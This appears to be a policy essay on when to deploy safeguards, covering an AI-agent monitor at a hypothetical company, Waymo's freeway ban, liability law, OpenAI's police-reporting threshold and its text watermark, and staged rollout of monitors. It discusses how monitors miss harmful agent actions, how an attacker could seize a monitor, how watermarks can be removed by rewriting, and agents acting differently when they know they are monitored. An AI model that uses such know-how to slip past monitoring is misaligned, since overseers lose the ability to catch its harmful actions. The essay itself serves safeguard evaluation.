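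The principle does not apply to the company's monitor, because the company can estimate the main probabilities, can switch the monitor off, and could lose its customer database with or without the monitor. A developer deciding whether to publish a model that might help someone build a biological weapon has a much stronger case for invoking the principle, but would still have to show that withholding the model does not risk a comparable disaster.

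### Whether deferring AI is safe

In *The Deferral Trap* (2026), David Mussington of the University of Maryland, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, applies a version of Sunstein's objection to computer security. The paper opens with Anthropic's decision in April to restrict its Claude Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could prepare before attackers had anything similar.

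Mussington's *The deferral trap*, published by SC Media, argues that an organisation that postpones AI usually assumes its situation will stay the same while it waits. But Chinese state-linked hackers are already inside American infrastructure networks, and attackers will keep adopting better tools. Meanwhile, the organisation's staff gain no experience in judging AI's output, and other organisations shape the standards it will later have to follow. The paper still places conditions on the use of AI: human judgement before any consequential action, outputs that staff can trace to their sources, control over sensitive data, and independent records.

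By the company's figures, the monitor's monthly net saving would rise from 1,100 to 3,600 units if harmful actions doubled to 200 a month. Each further month of delay would then forgo more than three times as much.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* gives a reason for restraint by modeling a firm that decides how much AI to deploy and how to protect itself. The most valuable uses require giving the AI access to data and authority to act, which also exposes the firm to larger losses. Firms with a lot to lose and weak controls therefore deploy less AI than would otherwise be best. The company's monitor could also expose it to larger losses. If an attacker who took over the monitor could do 100,000 units of harm, a 1.1% monthly chance of a takeover would cancel the monitor's entire saving.

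The disagreement is strongest over power grids, water systems and other infrastructure, where Mussington sees the most urgent need and where losses could be largest. The attacks SC Media lists are good evidence that the threat is growing, but they do not show that early adopters of AI suffered fewer break-ins. An operator can reduce the conflict by starting with tools that need little authority, such as one that searches a copy of its software for flaws, and delaying those that can change live systems until it has tested its controls.

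### Waymo and California's freeways

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had to decide where to place the burden of proof when Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly entered closed sections of freeway. The cars had already driven into active construction zones on 18 May. Waymo paused freeway rides and in June reported more than a dozen such incidents to the federal government, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that some of the cars had passed signs showing that a ramp was closed. Waymo updated its software, and by the end of July the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

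On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding that repeated incursions into zones where people were working posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

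Waymo could point to 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the human crash rates used in that comparison exclude freeways. The comparison also counts only crashes with injuries, so it would leave out what happened on Route 101 if, as Waymo said, nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The lack of injuries is limited reassurance, because even if 15 such incursions had all ended harmlessly, the chance of an injury in the next one could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The people in danger were road workers, whose added risk would barely affect an average over hundreds of millions of miles. The DMV had already tried restrictions and corrective measures after the May incidents, but they had not solved the problem.

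The DMV therefore reversed the burden of proof for freeways only. Waymo must now show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reported on 18 November that the department had given no timeline. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets, where the evidence in their favour is much better.

Barring driverless rides from the freeway also carries risk, because some passengers will travel there with a human driver instead, and human drivers also hit road workers. To judge whether the bar makes workers safer, the DMV would need to compare how often each kind of driver enters closed lanes per mile driven on the freeway, and how often someone is hurt. Without that comparison, a restriction limited to the roads in question is reasonable, but a ban on all driverless rides would be hard to justify.

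Waymo has since filed two federal safety recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on the fix for closed lanes but had finished the other update, for police directing traffic by hand, on 6 November. That recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer.

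Federal regulators are also investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update. Given that record, the DMV has good reason to require Waymo to show that the next fix works.

### Liability for attempted protection

Courts also assign the burden of proof, and they can make it legally safer for a company to do nothing. In American law, a bystander generally has no duty to rescue a stranger. But someone who undertakes to protect another person must use reasonable care, and may be liable if carelessness increases the danger or the other person relied on the protection. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground after a lighthouse lamp failed. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on the light,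 it had to take care to keep the lamp working or warn them that it was out.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because a failed safeguard can be worse than none if people have given up other protection. But it can also discourage a company from offering a safeguard that would help. Suppose customers win compensation for half of the harm they suffer when the monitor's records show what went wrong, but for only 5% when nobody looked. These are the company's monthly figures, in units of $100:

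| | Reviewers alone | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to customers | 3,500 | 1,400 |
| Compensation the company pays | 175 | 700 |
| Staff time lost to false alarms | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total cost to the company | 175 | 1,700 |

The monitor would spare customers 2,100 units of harm a month and cost the company an extra 1,525.

Courts can instead encourage deployment by treating the absence of a safeguard as negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. A federal appeals court held their owner liable even though most tugs did not carry radios. The judge, Learned Hand, later proposed that a precaution is required if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By this test, the company should install the monitor, because 1,400 units is less than 2,500.

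The company would be in a weaker legal position than a bystander because its own agents cause the damage. But an injured customer would still have to prove what the reviewers were missing, which is hard if the company has never measured it.

### Prodigy and Section 230

The best-known example of a penalty for attempted protection comes from the early internet. In 1991 a federal court ruled in *Cubby v. CompuServe* that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried. CompuServe did not review the newsletter before it appeared, so the court treated the company like a bookshop, which is generally not responsible for books it has no reason to suspect.

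Its competitor Prodigy presented itself as a family service. It published rules for users, screened messages for offensive words, and appointed volunteers who could delete posts. In October 1994 an anonymous user posted on its financial discussion board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president had committed fraud. The firm and its president sued Prodigy for defamation. Prodigy argued that it could not check the 60,000 messages it received each day.

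In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge ruled that Prodigy was responsible for its users' messages as a publisher because it had chosen to control what appeared. Prodigy's moderation had missed one message accusing Stratton Oakmont of fraud, which exposed it to liability that CompuServe had avoided by not reviewing content. A service that followed the two rulings would either stop moderating or delete anything that might lead to a lawsuit. Such deletions can remove accurate warnings, and Stratton Oakmont's founder and its president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

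Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, responded with what became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. One provision prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Another protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. According to the official report on the final bill, one of the section's purposes was to overrule the Prodigy decision.

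Section 230 did more than remove the penalty for moderation. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received many abusive calls and complained repeatedly. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts, so services that ignored complaints were protected too. The judges feared that liability after every complaint would encourage services to delete lawful posts and stop screening.

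Section 230 covers information from other people, so it would probably not protect the company when its own agent deletes a customer's records.

### Remedies and their costs

A legislature could give AI safeguards similar protection with conditions. The company might be exempt from liability for cases its monitor missed if it had tested the monitor with planted cases, disclosed the results and fixed the faults it knew about. It would remain liable for harm the monitor itself caused, for example through outages. But some customers would go uncompensated, and the company would have less reason to improve the monitor beyond what the conditions require.

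Liability protection alone would also not persuade this company to use the monitor. Its compensation payments with the monitor would fall from 700 units a month to 200, but lost staff time would bring its total cost to 1,200, compared with 175 without the monitor. If customers could recover half of their losses whether or not the company used a monitor, its total cost would be 1,750 units without the monitor and 1,700 with it. Holding the company liable for losses that occur without the monitor would therefore encourage adoption more than excusing the monitor's failures.

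Legislators can do this directly by imposing a duty to act, as plaintiffs are asking courts to do in lawsuits over OpenAI's failure to report a user. A duty to use a monitor is easy to enforce, but a company could satisfy it with a bad monitor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists such problems, including rules based on the number of policies and training sessions instead of results. It also warns that severe penalties combined with uncertain rules lead firms to avoid uses that the regulator would have allowed. It generally recommends specifying the outcome, measuring it, and keeping the rule proportionate to the risk. For the company, this could mean limiting the share of planted cases that get past the monitor and reviewers together, with a lighter requirement for small firms.

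A less burdensome measure is to require a written record whenever a company decides not to deploy a safeguard. The EU's code already requires developers to give their reasons for releasing a model. The company would similarly record which baseline it used, how much harm it expected with and without the monitor, who made the decision, and when it would review it. An injured customer could then find out whether the company had compared the two risks or only avoided the one it might be blamed for.

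Such records could also discourage honest analysis. A manager may avoid estimating that 70 incidents a month are missed if a plaintiff's lawyer might read the estimate. The law could let companies file the records confidentially with a regulator and limit their use in lawsuits, but injured customers would lose some of the evidence they need. A reasonable compromise would protect a company's estimates but not the underlying incident data, and would withdraw that protection if the company had never measured how often its current arrangement failed.

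## Police reports and text watermarks as deployment decisions

OpenAI has twice withheld a safeguard it could have used. In June 2025 it decided not to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people. Around the time it was setting up reviews of such cases, it was also withholding a watermark that could identify text written by ChatGPT. The stakes are very different, and a false alarm rate that would be excellent for a watermark is far too high for a system that sends police to people's homes.

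### The account that OpenAI banned

The user had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some saw signs of real violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

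According to police, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at a school, and died by suicide. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack.

At the time of the ban, OpenAI reported users only if they posed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it judged that this user did not. The company said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical article from the law firm Edelson, cites a company statement about the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person.

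The law let OpenAI decide whether to tell the police. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that American and Canadian law both allow a company to give the police a user's data in an emergency, but neither requires it. The American exception applies only when the company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay", so a company that reported every worrying conversation could break the law.

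### Looser criteria and a lawsuit

Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would now report the same account to the police. In the letter, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can treat the risk as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases, and OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct point of contact.

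The letter dates the work on the criteria only to "several months ago". If OpenAI loosened them before the attack, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had banned earlier in the year, and reviewers might have looked at this one again in time. Any company that changes such a rule should recheck its recent borderline cases.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Eby had already asked for a national threshold for reporting users, so that the decision would not depend on each company's policy.

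On 21 September the province sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. It alleges that the review team recommended telling the police and that the leadership refused. No court has tested the allegations. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Weichel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

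The lawsuit relies heavily on the fact that OpenAI's system and staff had noticed the user, much as Prodigy's moderation counted against it in court.

### One dangerous person in 1,100 flags

To see why OpenAI might hesitate to report users, suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning a serious attack, and that an automated system flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about one in 1,100 flagged users would be dangerous.

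Even if the false alarm rate were 100 times lower, the system would flag about 1,000 harmless people, and only one flag in 12 would be correct.

Human review improves these odds but misses some of the dangerous people. Suppose reviewers refer 80% of the dangerous people they see, and 1% of the others, for a second, more thorough review. That leaves 72 dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones. If the company then reports 75% of the remaining dangerous people and 5% of the harmless ones to police, about half of its reports (54 of 104) would be correct, but it would have missed 46 of the 100 people planning an attack.

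Whether the second review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong report does. Suppose an attack causes 10,000 units of harm and police prevent one in five of the attacks they are warned about. Each correct report then prevents 2,000 units on average. The table shows the net harm prevented if each wrong report causes one unit of harm, such as an awkward conversation at the door, or 100 units, such as weeks in custody.

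| Whom the company reports | Dangerous people | Harmless people | Net benefit at 1 unit | Net benefit at 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flagged | 90 | 100,000 | 80,000 | −9,820,000 |
| Those who pass one review | 72 | 1,000 | 143,000 | 44,000 |
| Those who pass both reviews | 54 | 50 | 107,950 | 103,000 |

The second review prevents reports on 950 harmless people but also on 18 dangerous ones, so it is the better policy only if a wrong report does more than about 38 units of harm. The calculation also assumes that police respond equally well however many reports they receive. Police who received 100,000 reports, nearly all of them wrong, would probably start to ignore the chatbot company, much as hospital staff ignored the sepsis alarm.

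OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff now review flagged conversations in context and pass a small share on for a more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. The number of staff matters as much as their judgement. At ten minutes a flag, the first review in the example would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content it was meant to read.

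### Information that only the police had

Reviewers who see only a conversation often cannot tell a violent fantasy from a plan, but the police may have other information. In Tumbler Ridge, they had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, the Journal reported. Nobody had combined this history with the conversations OpenAI had.

In the example, suppose that half of the 72 dangerous people who pass the first review have a worrying police record, compared with 2.5% of the 1,000 harmless people. If police checked their files and visited only those with such a record, they would visit 36 dangerous people and 25 harmless ones. More than half of the visits would be to people planning an attack, compared with one in 15 without the check. But police would still receive private conversations from all 1,000 harmless people.

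Van Dort proposes something similar, modelled on the American system for reporting child abuse images. Companies would have to send serious threats to a central tipline, where independent experts would decide which to pass to police. These experts would probably make better decisions than company staff who have to think about lawsuits and customers. But if the law required companies to report everything their algorithms flagged, the experts would have to review all 100,000 false alarms. A law that required reports only after a first human review would be more workable. Van Dort accepts that even a reporting law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent.

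A company can also act without reporting a user to the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). A ban alone does little to stop an attack, and it can leave the company knowing less about a user its staff are worried about. OpenAI discovered that the Tumbler Ridge user had a second account only after the user's name became public.

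People who know that a chatbot company may call the police will be less willing to tell the chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it might have calmed down or directed to help. Some will move to unmonitored services. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The possibility is a reason to watch how users behave after a policy change, but it isn't enough to conclude that reporting does more harm than good.

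### What OpenAI could have known in June 2025

In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI knew that the user had written about gun violence over several days and that some of its staff thought the danger was real. It probably did not know about the police visits or the guns. The user's online activity elsewhere, including a videogame that simulated a mass shooting, became widely known only after the attack.

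The attack doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. Suppose one in 200 accounts that looked like this one belonged to a future attacker. If a wrong report does one unit of harm, the harms in the earlier table make reporting worthwhile when more than about one in 2,000 such accounts belong to future attackers, so the company should report these accounts. If a wrong report does 100 units of harm, the threshold is about one in 21, and the company should keep looking for other evidence before it calls the police.

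The most useful missing figure is the number of other accounts that divided OpenAI's staff in the same way. Reporting them all would have had little downside if there were five, but the leaders' reluctance is easier to defend if there were 50,000. According to the attorney general of British Columbia, OpenAI has also refused to give the province the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge how alarming they were.

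Even without those figures, the old threshold looks too strict. It required credible and imminent danger, and people rarely tell a chatbot when they plan to act. OpenAI later stopped requiring a stated target, means and timing, which suggests it reached the same view. The province's claim that one phone call could have prevented the attack is harder to assess, because the police already knew the user and had acted before. A report would have given them another reason to act, eight months before the attack.

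Omission bias may have influenced the decision not to report the account. OpenAI would have caused the harm if officers had frightened a harmless teenager, whereas a killing would be the killer's fault. Since February, publicity about the shooting has probably pushed employees towards reporting. OpenAI can easily say it would report the account today, because everyone now knows the outcome. The statement would be more informative if the company also said how many harmless people it would report under the new criteria.

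### More than 200 reports to police

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and that these reports were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of the users or conversations involved. OpenAI also did not give the number of arrests or charges.

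The figure could reflect very good or very poor performance. OpenAI might have reported 150 of 160 dangerous users along with 50 harmless ones, or 5 of 1,000 dangerous users along with 195 harmless ones.

OpenAI supported its claim with two news reports. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. In Florida, police arrested a man after OpenAI reported what it took to be a detailed plan to murder his ex-girlfriend, according to an AI-generated OECD summary, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026).

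These reports may well have saved lives. But an arrest shows only that police took a report seriously, and two chosen examples can't be used to judge the other 200 or so. The Brazilian case also suggests that a wrong report can do much more harm than cause an awkward conversation, because the man, if innocent, lost nearly two months of his life.

### Figures for the 2027 report

OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 that will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It has not named the measures it will publish. To show whether its reports to police do more good than harm, it would need to include:

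- the number of users and conversations checked, flagged, reviewed and reported, by country;
- how many reports police considered credible, and how many led to a search, an arrest, a charge or nothing;
- how many people police detained and later cleared;
- known attacks by people who had used ChatGPT, including whether the system flagged them and what reviewers decided;
- the time from the first flag to the report;
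- how many of the reports the old criteria would also have produced.

Missed cases will be the hardest to count. In the example, the first review correctly dismisses 99,000 harmless people but also wrongly dismisses 18 dangerous ones. An auditor who rechecked 1,000 dismissed flags at random would have about a one in six chance of finding any of the 18. OpenAI would do better to recheck the cases that reviewers disagreed about, and to search for accounts belonging to any attacker the police name.

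OpenAI already publishes this sort of detail elsewhere. Its *Trust & transparency* page says that it made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI listed how many government requests for user data it received and how many it answered with data; it did so for one of ten emergency requests. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published documentation for a system that detects child abuse images, which covers how often the system's flags are correct in live use and how it performs for different demographic groups. A report on violence could follow the same pattern without identifying anyone.

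### The detector that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has much better data on its attempts to identify AI-written text. In January 2023, two months after it launched ChatGPT, it released a detector that used a text's style to estimate whether an AI had written it. In OpenAI's tests, the detector correctly flagged 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

Suppose a university receives 100,000 essays, 20,000 of them written by AI. OpenAI's detector would flag 5,200 of the AI-written essays and 7,200 of the essays students wrote themselves. Most of the accused students would be innocent, and most of the AI-written essays would get through. OpenAI withdrew the detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

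That was a sound decision, but it did not stop teachers from looking for AI-written essays using their own judgement or other companies' detectors, some of which were worse for particular groups. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for an English exam. On average, the detectors classed 61% of these essays as AI-written, though they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. This was probably because the detectors treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI.

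### The watermark that OpenAI kept back

A watermark avoids this problem because it does not rely on style. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from several plausible candidates. With a watermark, a secret key assigns each candidate a score that looks random, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose candidates with high scores. Readers do not notice the change, but anyone with the key can check whether a text contains more high-scoring words than chance would produce.

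A text watermark can be very reliable for an essay but nearly useless for a short message. Suppose that half the words in ordinary text score high, compared with 60% in watermarked text. In a 100-word passage, a threshold of 66 high-scoring words would wrongly flag about one human text in 1,000 but catch only about 13% of watermarked texts. In a 1,000-word passage, a threshold of 549 would give the same false alarm rate and catch more than 99.9%.

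The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had kept such a watermark ready for about a year and that it was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough text. The table compares this watermark with the old detector at the imaginary university, assuming that ChatGPT wrote all the AI essays and that the watermark wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones.

| Tool | AI essays caught | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
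|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 detector | 5,200 | 7,200 | 42% |
| Watermark | 19,980 | 80 | 99.6% |
| Watermark, removed from half the AI essays | 9,990 | 80 | 99.2% |

The false alarm rate is 0.1%, as in the example about dangerous users. In that example only one flag in 1,100 was correct, while here only one in 250 is wrong, because AI-written essays are common and people planning an attack are extremely rare.

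### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

OpenAI gave two main reasons for caution after the Journal's report. The first was that people could remove the watermark by thoroughly rewriting the text, though it survived light editing. Removal reduces the number of essays the watermark catches but hardly affects how reliable a flag is, as the last row of the table shows. The danger is in treating an unmarked essay as proof of honest work, because in the example about 11% of the unmarked essays would still be AI-written, down from 20% without any check.

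The second reason was that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. The watermark would correctly show that ChatGPT had produced the words, but a teacher might treat legitimate help with grammar as cheating. Schools can reduce this harm by saying which uses they allow. They have less control over the problem the Stanford researchers found, where detectors accuse people who never used AI. Non-native speakers suffer most from these false accusations, so the watermark might well have treated them more fairly than the tools teachers already have.

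The Journal also described a commercial reason to withhold the watermark. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. People often exaggerate such intentions, but even a much smaller loss would be expensive. But a separate survey for OpenAI found that people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one, and the company's tests found that the watermark did not make ChatGPT's answers worse.

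If ChatGPT's text had always carried a watermark, OpenAI would have struggled to justify removing it. This suggests that the company didn't add one because it was reluctant to change, rather than because it was convinced that unmarked text was better.

### Google's decision

Google made the opposite choice with SynthID, its family of watermarks for AI-generated content, and began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in May 2024. Its researchers described the method in *Nature* that October. The model draws several candidate words and narrows them to one through a knockout tournament, in which a secret key determines the winner of each round.

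Google tested the watermark's effect on users by comparing ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This is strong evidence that the watermark did not noticeably reduce quality, but the test could not measure harm from false accusations. Google also accepted the limits that had worried OpenAI. Its watermark works less well on factual answers, where the model has few words to choose from, and on thoroughly rewritten text.

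Adding a watermark and giving people a detector are separate decisions. The watermark does almost no harm by itself, because nobody can use it to accuse a student without a detector. Google at first let few outsiders check text, and when it announced a detector for general use in 2025, it began with a small group of testers. OpenAI could have done the same and learned how often the watermark survived in real essays before any teacher relied on it.

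Google's decision also weakened OpenAI's commercial argument, since one of OpenAI's largest rivals now marked its text. But each company's watermark identifies only text from its own models, so a student could still choose an unmarked chatbot unless a rule required the whole industry to use watermarks.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that machines can recognise it, as far as technically feasible. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

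California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. It does not cover text, so a company can comply without marking AI-generated essays. The legislature postponed the Act's start from January to August 2026.

OpenAI marks the images its models produce with information about their origin, and the policy agenda it published in June covers deepfakes and content provenance (OpenAI, 2026). It does not appear to have announced a watermark for ChatGPT's text. In 2024 it said it was also exploring signed metadata, a digital label attached to a text. The label would cause no false alarms, because nobody could forge the signature, but it is easily lost when someone copies the words. The European rule calls for marks that are robust as well as reliable, so a label alone may not be enough.

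### Who paid for waiting

In both cases, the harm from withholding the safeguard fell mainly on people who did not make the decision and often did not use the product.

| | Reporting users to police | Marking text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the company holds back | Victims of an attack | Teachers, readers, honest students, and writers accused by worse detectors |
| Harm from false alarms | Users and their families | Writers wrongly accused of using AI |
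| Cost to the company | Review staff, lost trust, lawsuits | Lost users |
| Evidence when it decided | Conversations and divided staff, with few known outcomes | Repeated tests of accuracy and quality |

Most of the false alarms would have affected OpenAI's customers, who can complain or leave, while the children in Tumbler Ridge had no such influence on the company. A company in this position will tend to withhold safeguards too often even if its managers have no omission bias. That is a good reason for an outside body to set the threshold for police reports and for the law to require every company to use watermarks.

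OpenAI had much better evidence about the watermark than about its threshold for police reports. It could generate as much marked text as it liked and count the detector's errors, so by 2024 it had little reason to keep the watermark out of ChatGPT entirely, though it had good reasons to be careful about who could use the detector. It could not test the police-report threshold in the same way, because real attackers are rare and a prevented attack looks much like a false alarm.

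OpenAI could still learn more than it has about when to report users to the police. For example, it could give an independent research body the borderline cases it decided not to report, and the researchers could check a year later how many of those users had been charged with a violent crime. This would expose some private information to the researchers, and the results would come too late for the first victims, but OpenAI could find out that its threshold was too high without waiting for another massacre.

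## Deploying in stages, with rules for stopping

A company can test most safeguards by giving them power gradually, though OpenAI could not stage attacks to test its threshold for police reports. The company with the monitor could first let it judge actions without blocking any. It could then let the monitor block actions for a few teams, and later for every team while the reviewers keep working. The company would retire the reviewers or withdraw the monitor only after that.

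### Shadow running

In a month of shadow running, the monitor would record a verdict on each of the million actions. The company would see roughly how many harmless actions the monitor would have blocked, and whether it flagged the 30 incidents that the reviewers found. The company could measure the monitor's detection rate with planted cases, and count the times it was slow or offline, which would have delayed the agents if they had needed its approval.

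The month has a cost, because a monitor that was blocking actions would have saved a net 1,100 units of harm.

Shadow running also provides no evidence about what happens after a block, because the monitor never blocks anything. The company has assumed that agents recover from 90% of wrong blocks without help, and the monitor is worthwhile only if they recover from at least 79%. Shadow running cannot test that assumption, or show whether a block would corrupt half-moved records or whether staff would become careless.

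### Replaying recorded runs

Some of this evidence is available before any live trial. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out how much a company can learn about a planned change to an AI agent from records of what the agent did without it. Their method has five steps:

1. Describe the change, set the rule for approving it, and decide how to score a run that the monitor ends early.
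2. Apply the new monitor to each recorded run, up to the first point where it would have changed what happened.
3. Keep the recorded outcome if there is no such point. If the monitor would have ended the run, count only the harm done before then.
4. If the agent would have carried on after a block, look for similar recorded cases, restart the agent from a saved copy of its environment, or calculate the best and worst possible outcomes.
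5. Approve or reject the change if the resulting limits allow it, and otherwise name the evidence that is missing.

The fourth step deals with outcomes that are not in the records. Suppose the company replays 1,000 recorded runs, 40 of which caused harm. The monitor would have blocked nothing in 900 of them, and ten of those caused harm. In the other 100, it would have blocked an action, and the agent would then have tried something not in the records. Five of those 100 had already caused harm before the block. With the monitor, between 15 and 110 runs would cause harm, depending on how many of the remaining 95 went wrong. That range includes the current figure of 40, so the company cannot tell from the records alone whether the monitor helps. If it restarts those 95 runs from saved copies and four cause harm, the total is 19, less than half the current figure.

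Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 7,200 recorded runs of an agent in a sealed test environment, where about 34% of runs broke the rules. They considered two monitors that refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. They would approve a monitor only if they could be 95% confident that at most 25% of runs would cause harm, with a similar test for the share of tasks completed.

| Share of runs that cause harm | Lenient monitor | Strict monitor |
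|---|---|---|
| Range from the records alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Estimate after restarting the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Result in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The records alone were not enough to decide either case. The restarts led to the same decisions as the live runs, with about half as many calls to the agent as a sufficiently large live test would have needed. A company that took the shortcut of treating every refusal as the end of the run would have calculated 24.45% for the lenient monitor, just under the limit, and approved a monitor that did too much harm in practice.

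With this method, companies can also certify a lower harm limit if they record when harm occurs within a run. When Zhao and colleagues left out that time, the lowest limit they could certify for one monitor rose from 6.4% to 15.9%, because the harm might have come before the monitor stepped in.

Replay works only if nothing else changes and the agent does not know about the monitor. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the monitor, it abandoned more runs than they had predicted from the records. A new model repeated none of 99 recorded runs, so switching models requires fresh tests. Their agents were also fairly small models that did not try to evade oversight, and the results may not carry over to stronger models that do.

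### A small trial

The company could next let the monitor block actions for a tenth of its teams, chosen at random. In one month, about two harmful actions would get past the monitor, compared with seven if those teams had only the reviewers. Numbers this small are unreliable, because a monitor that works as expected would let through three or more about a third of the time, and a monitor no better than the reviewers would let through three or fewer about 8% of the time. After three months, the expected numbers are six and 21, which are far enough apart that chance would rarely make one look like the other. Both groups also need thorough audits, since the comparison can include only the incidents that someone finds.

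A trial shows how agents and staff respond to real blocks, but it can miss effects that depend on scale. For example, an outage that stops a tenth of the agents is a nuisance, but one that stops all of them may halt the business. Managers might also move risky work to teams without the monitor, which would make the monitor look better than it is.

### Wider use and retirement

When the company extends the monitor to every team, it should keep its reviewers for longer than the incidents they catch would justify. They would find only about six of the 20 incidents that the monitor misses each month, which prevents 300 units of harm. But if a faulty update silently disabled the monitor, they would find about one incident a day instead of one or two a week, and they would probably notice the increase within a week or so. Without them, the company might first learn of the failure from its customers.

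This stage also allows time for slow problems to appear, such as reviewers becoming less attentive. It cannot show what will happen without the reviewers, so the company should phase out the reviews in stages too. It could stop the reading on a few randomly chosen systems and compare them with the rest. Even after that, someone should keep reading a small sample.

Withdrawing the monitor needs similar care. If the reviewers' detection rate has fallen from 30% to 10%, the company should rebuild their skills before switching off the monitor, unless the monitor is doing serious damage.

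### Rare disasters and adversaries who adapt

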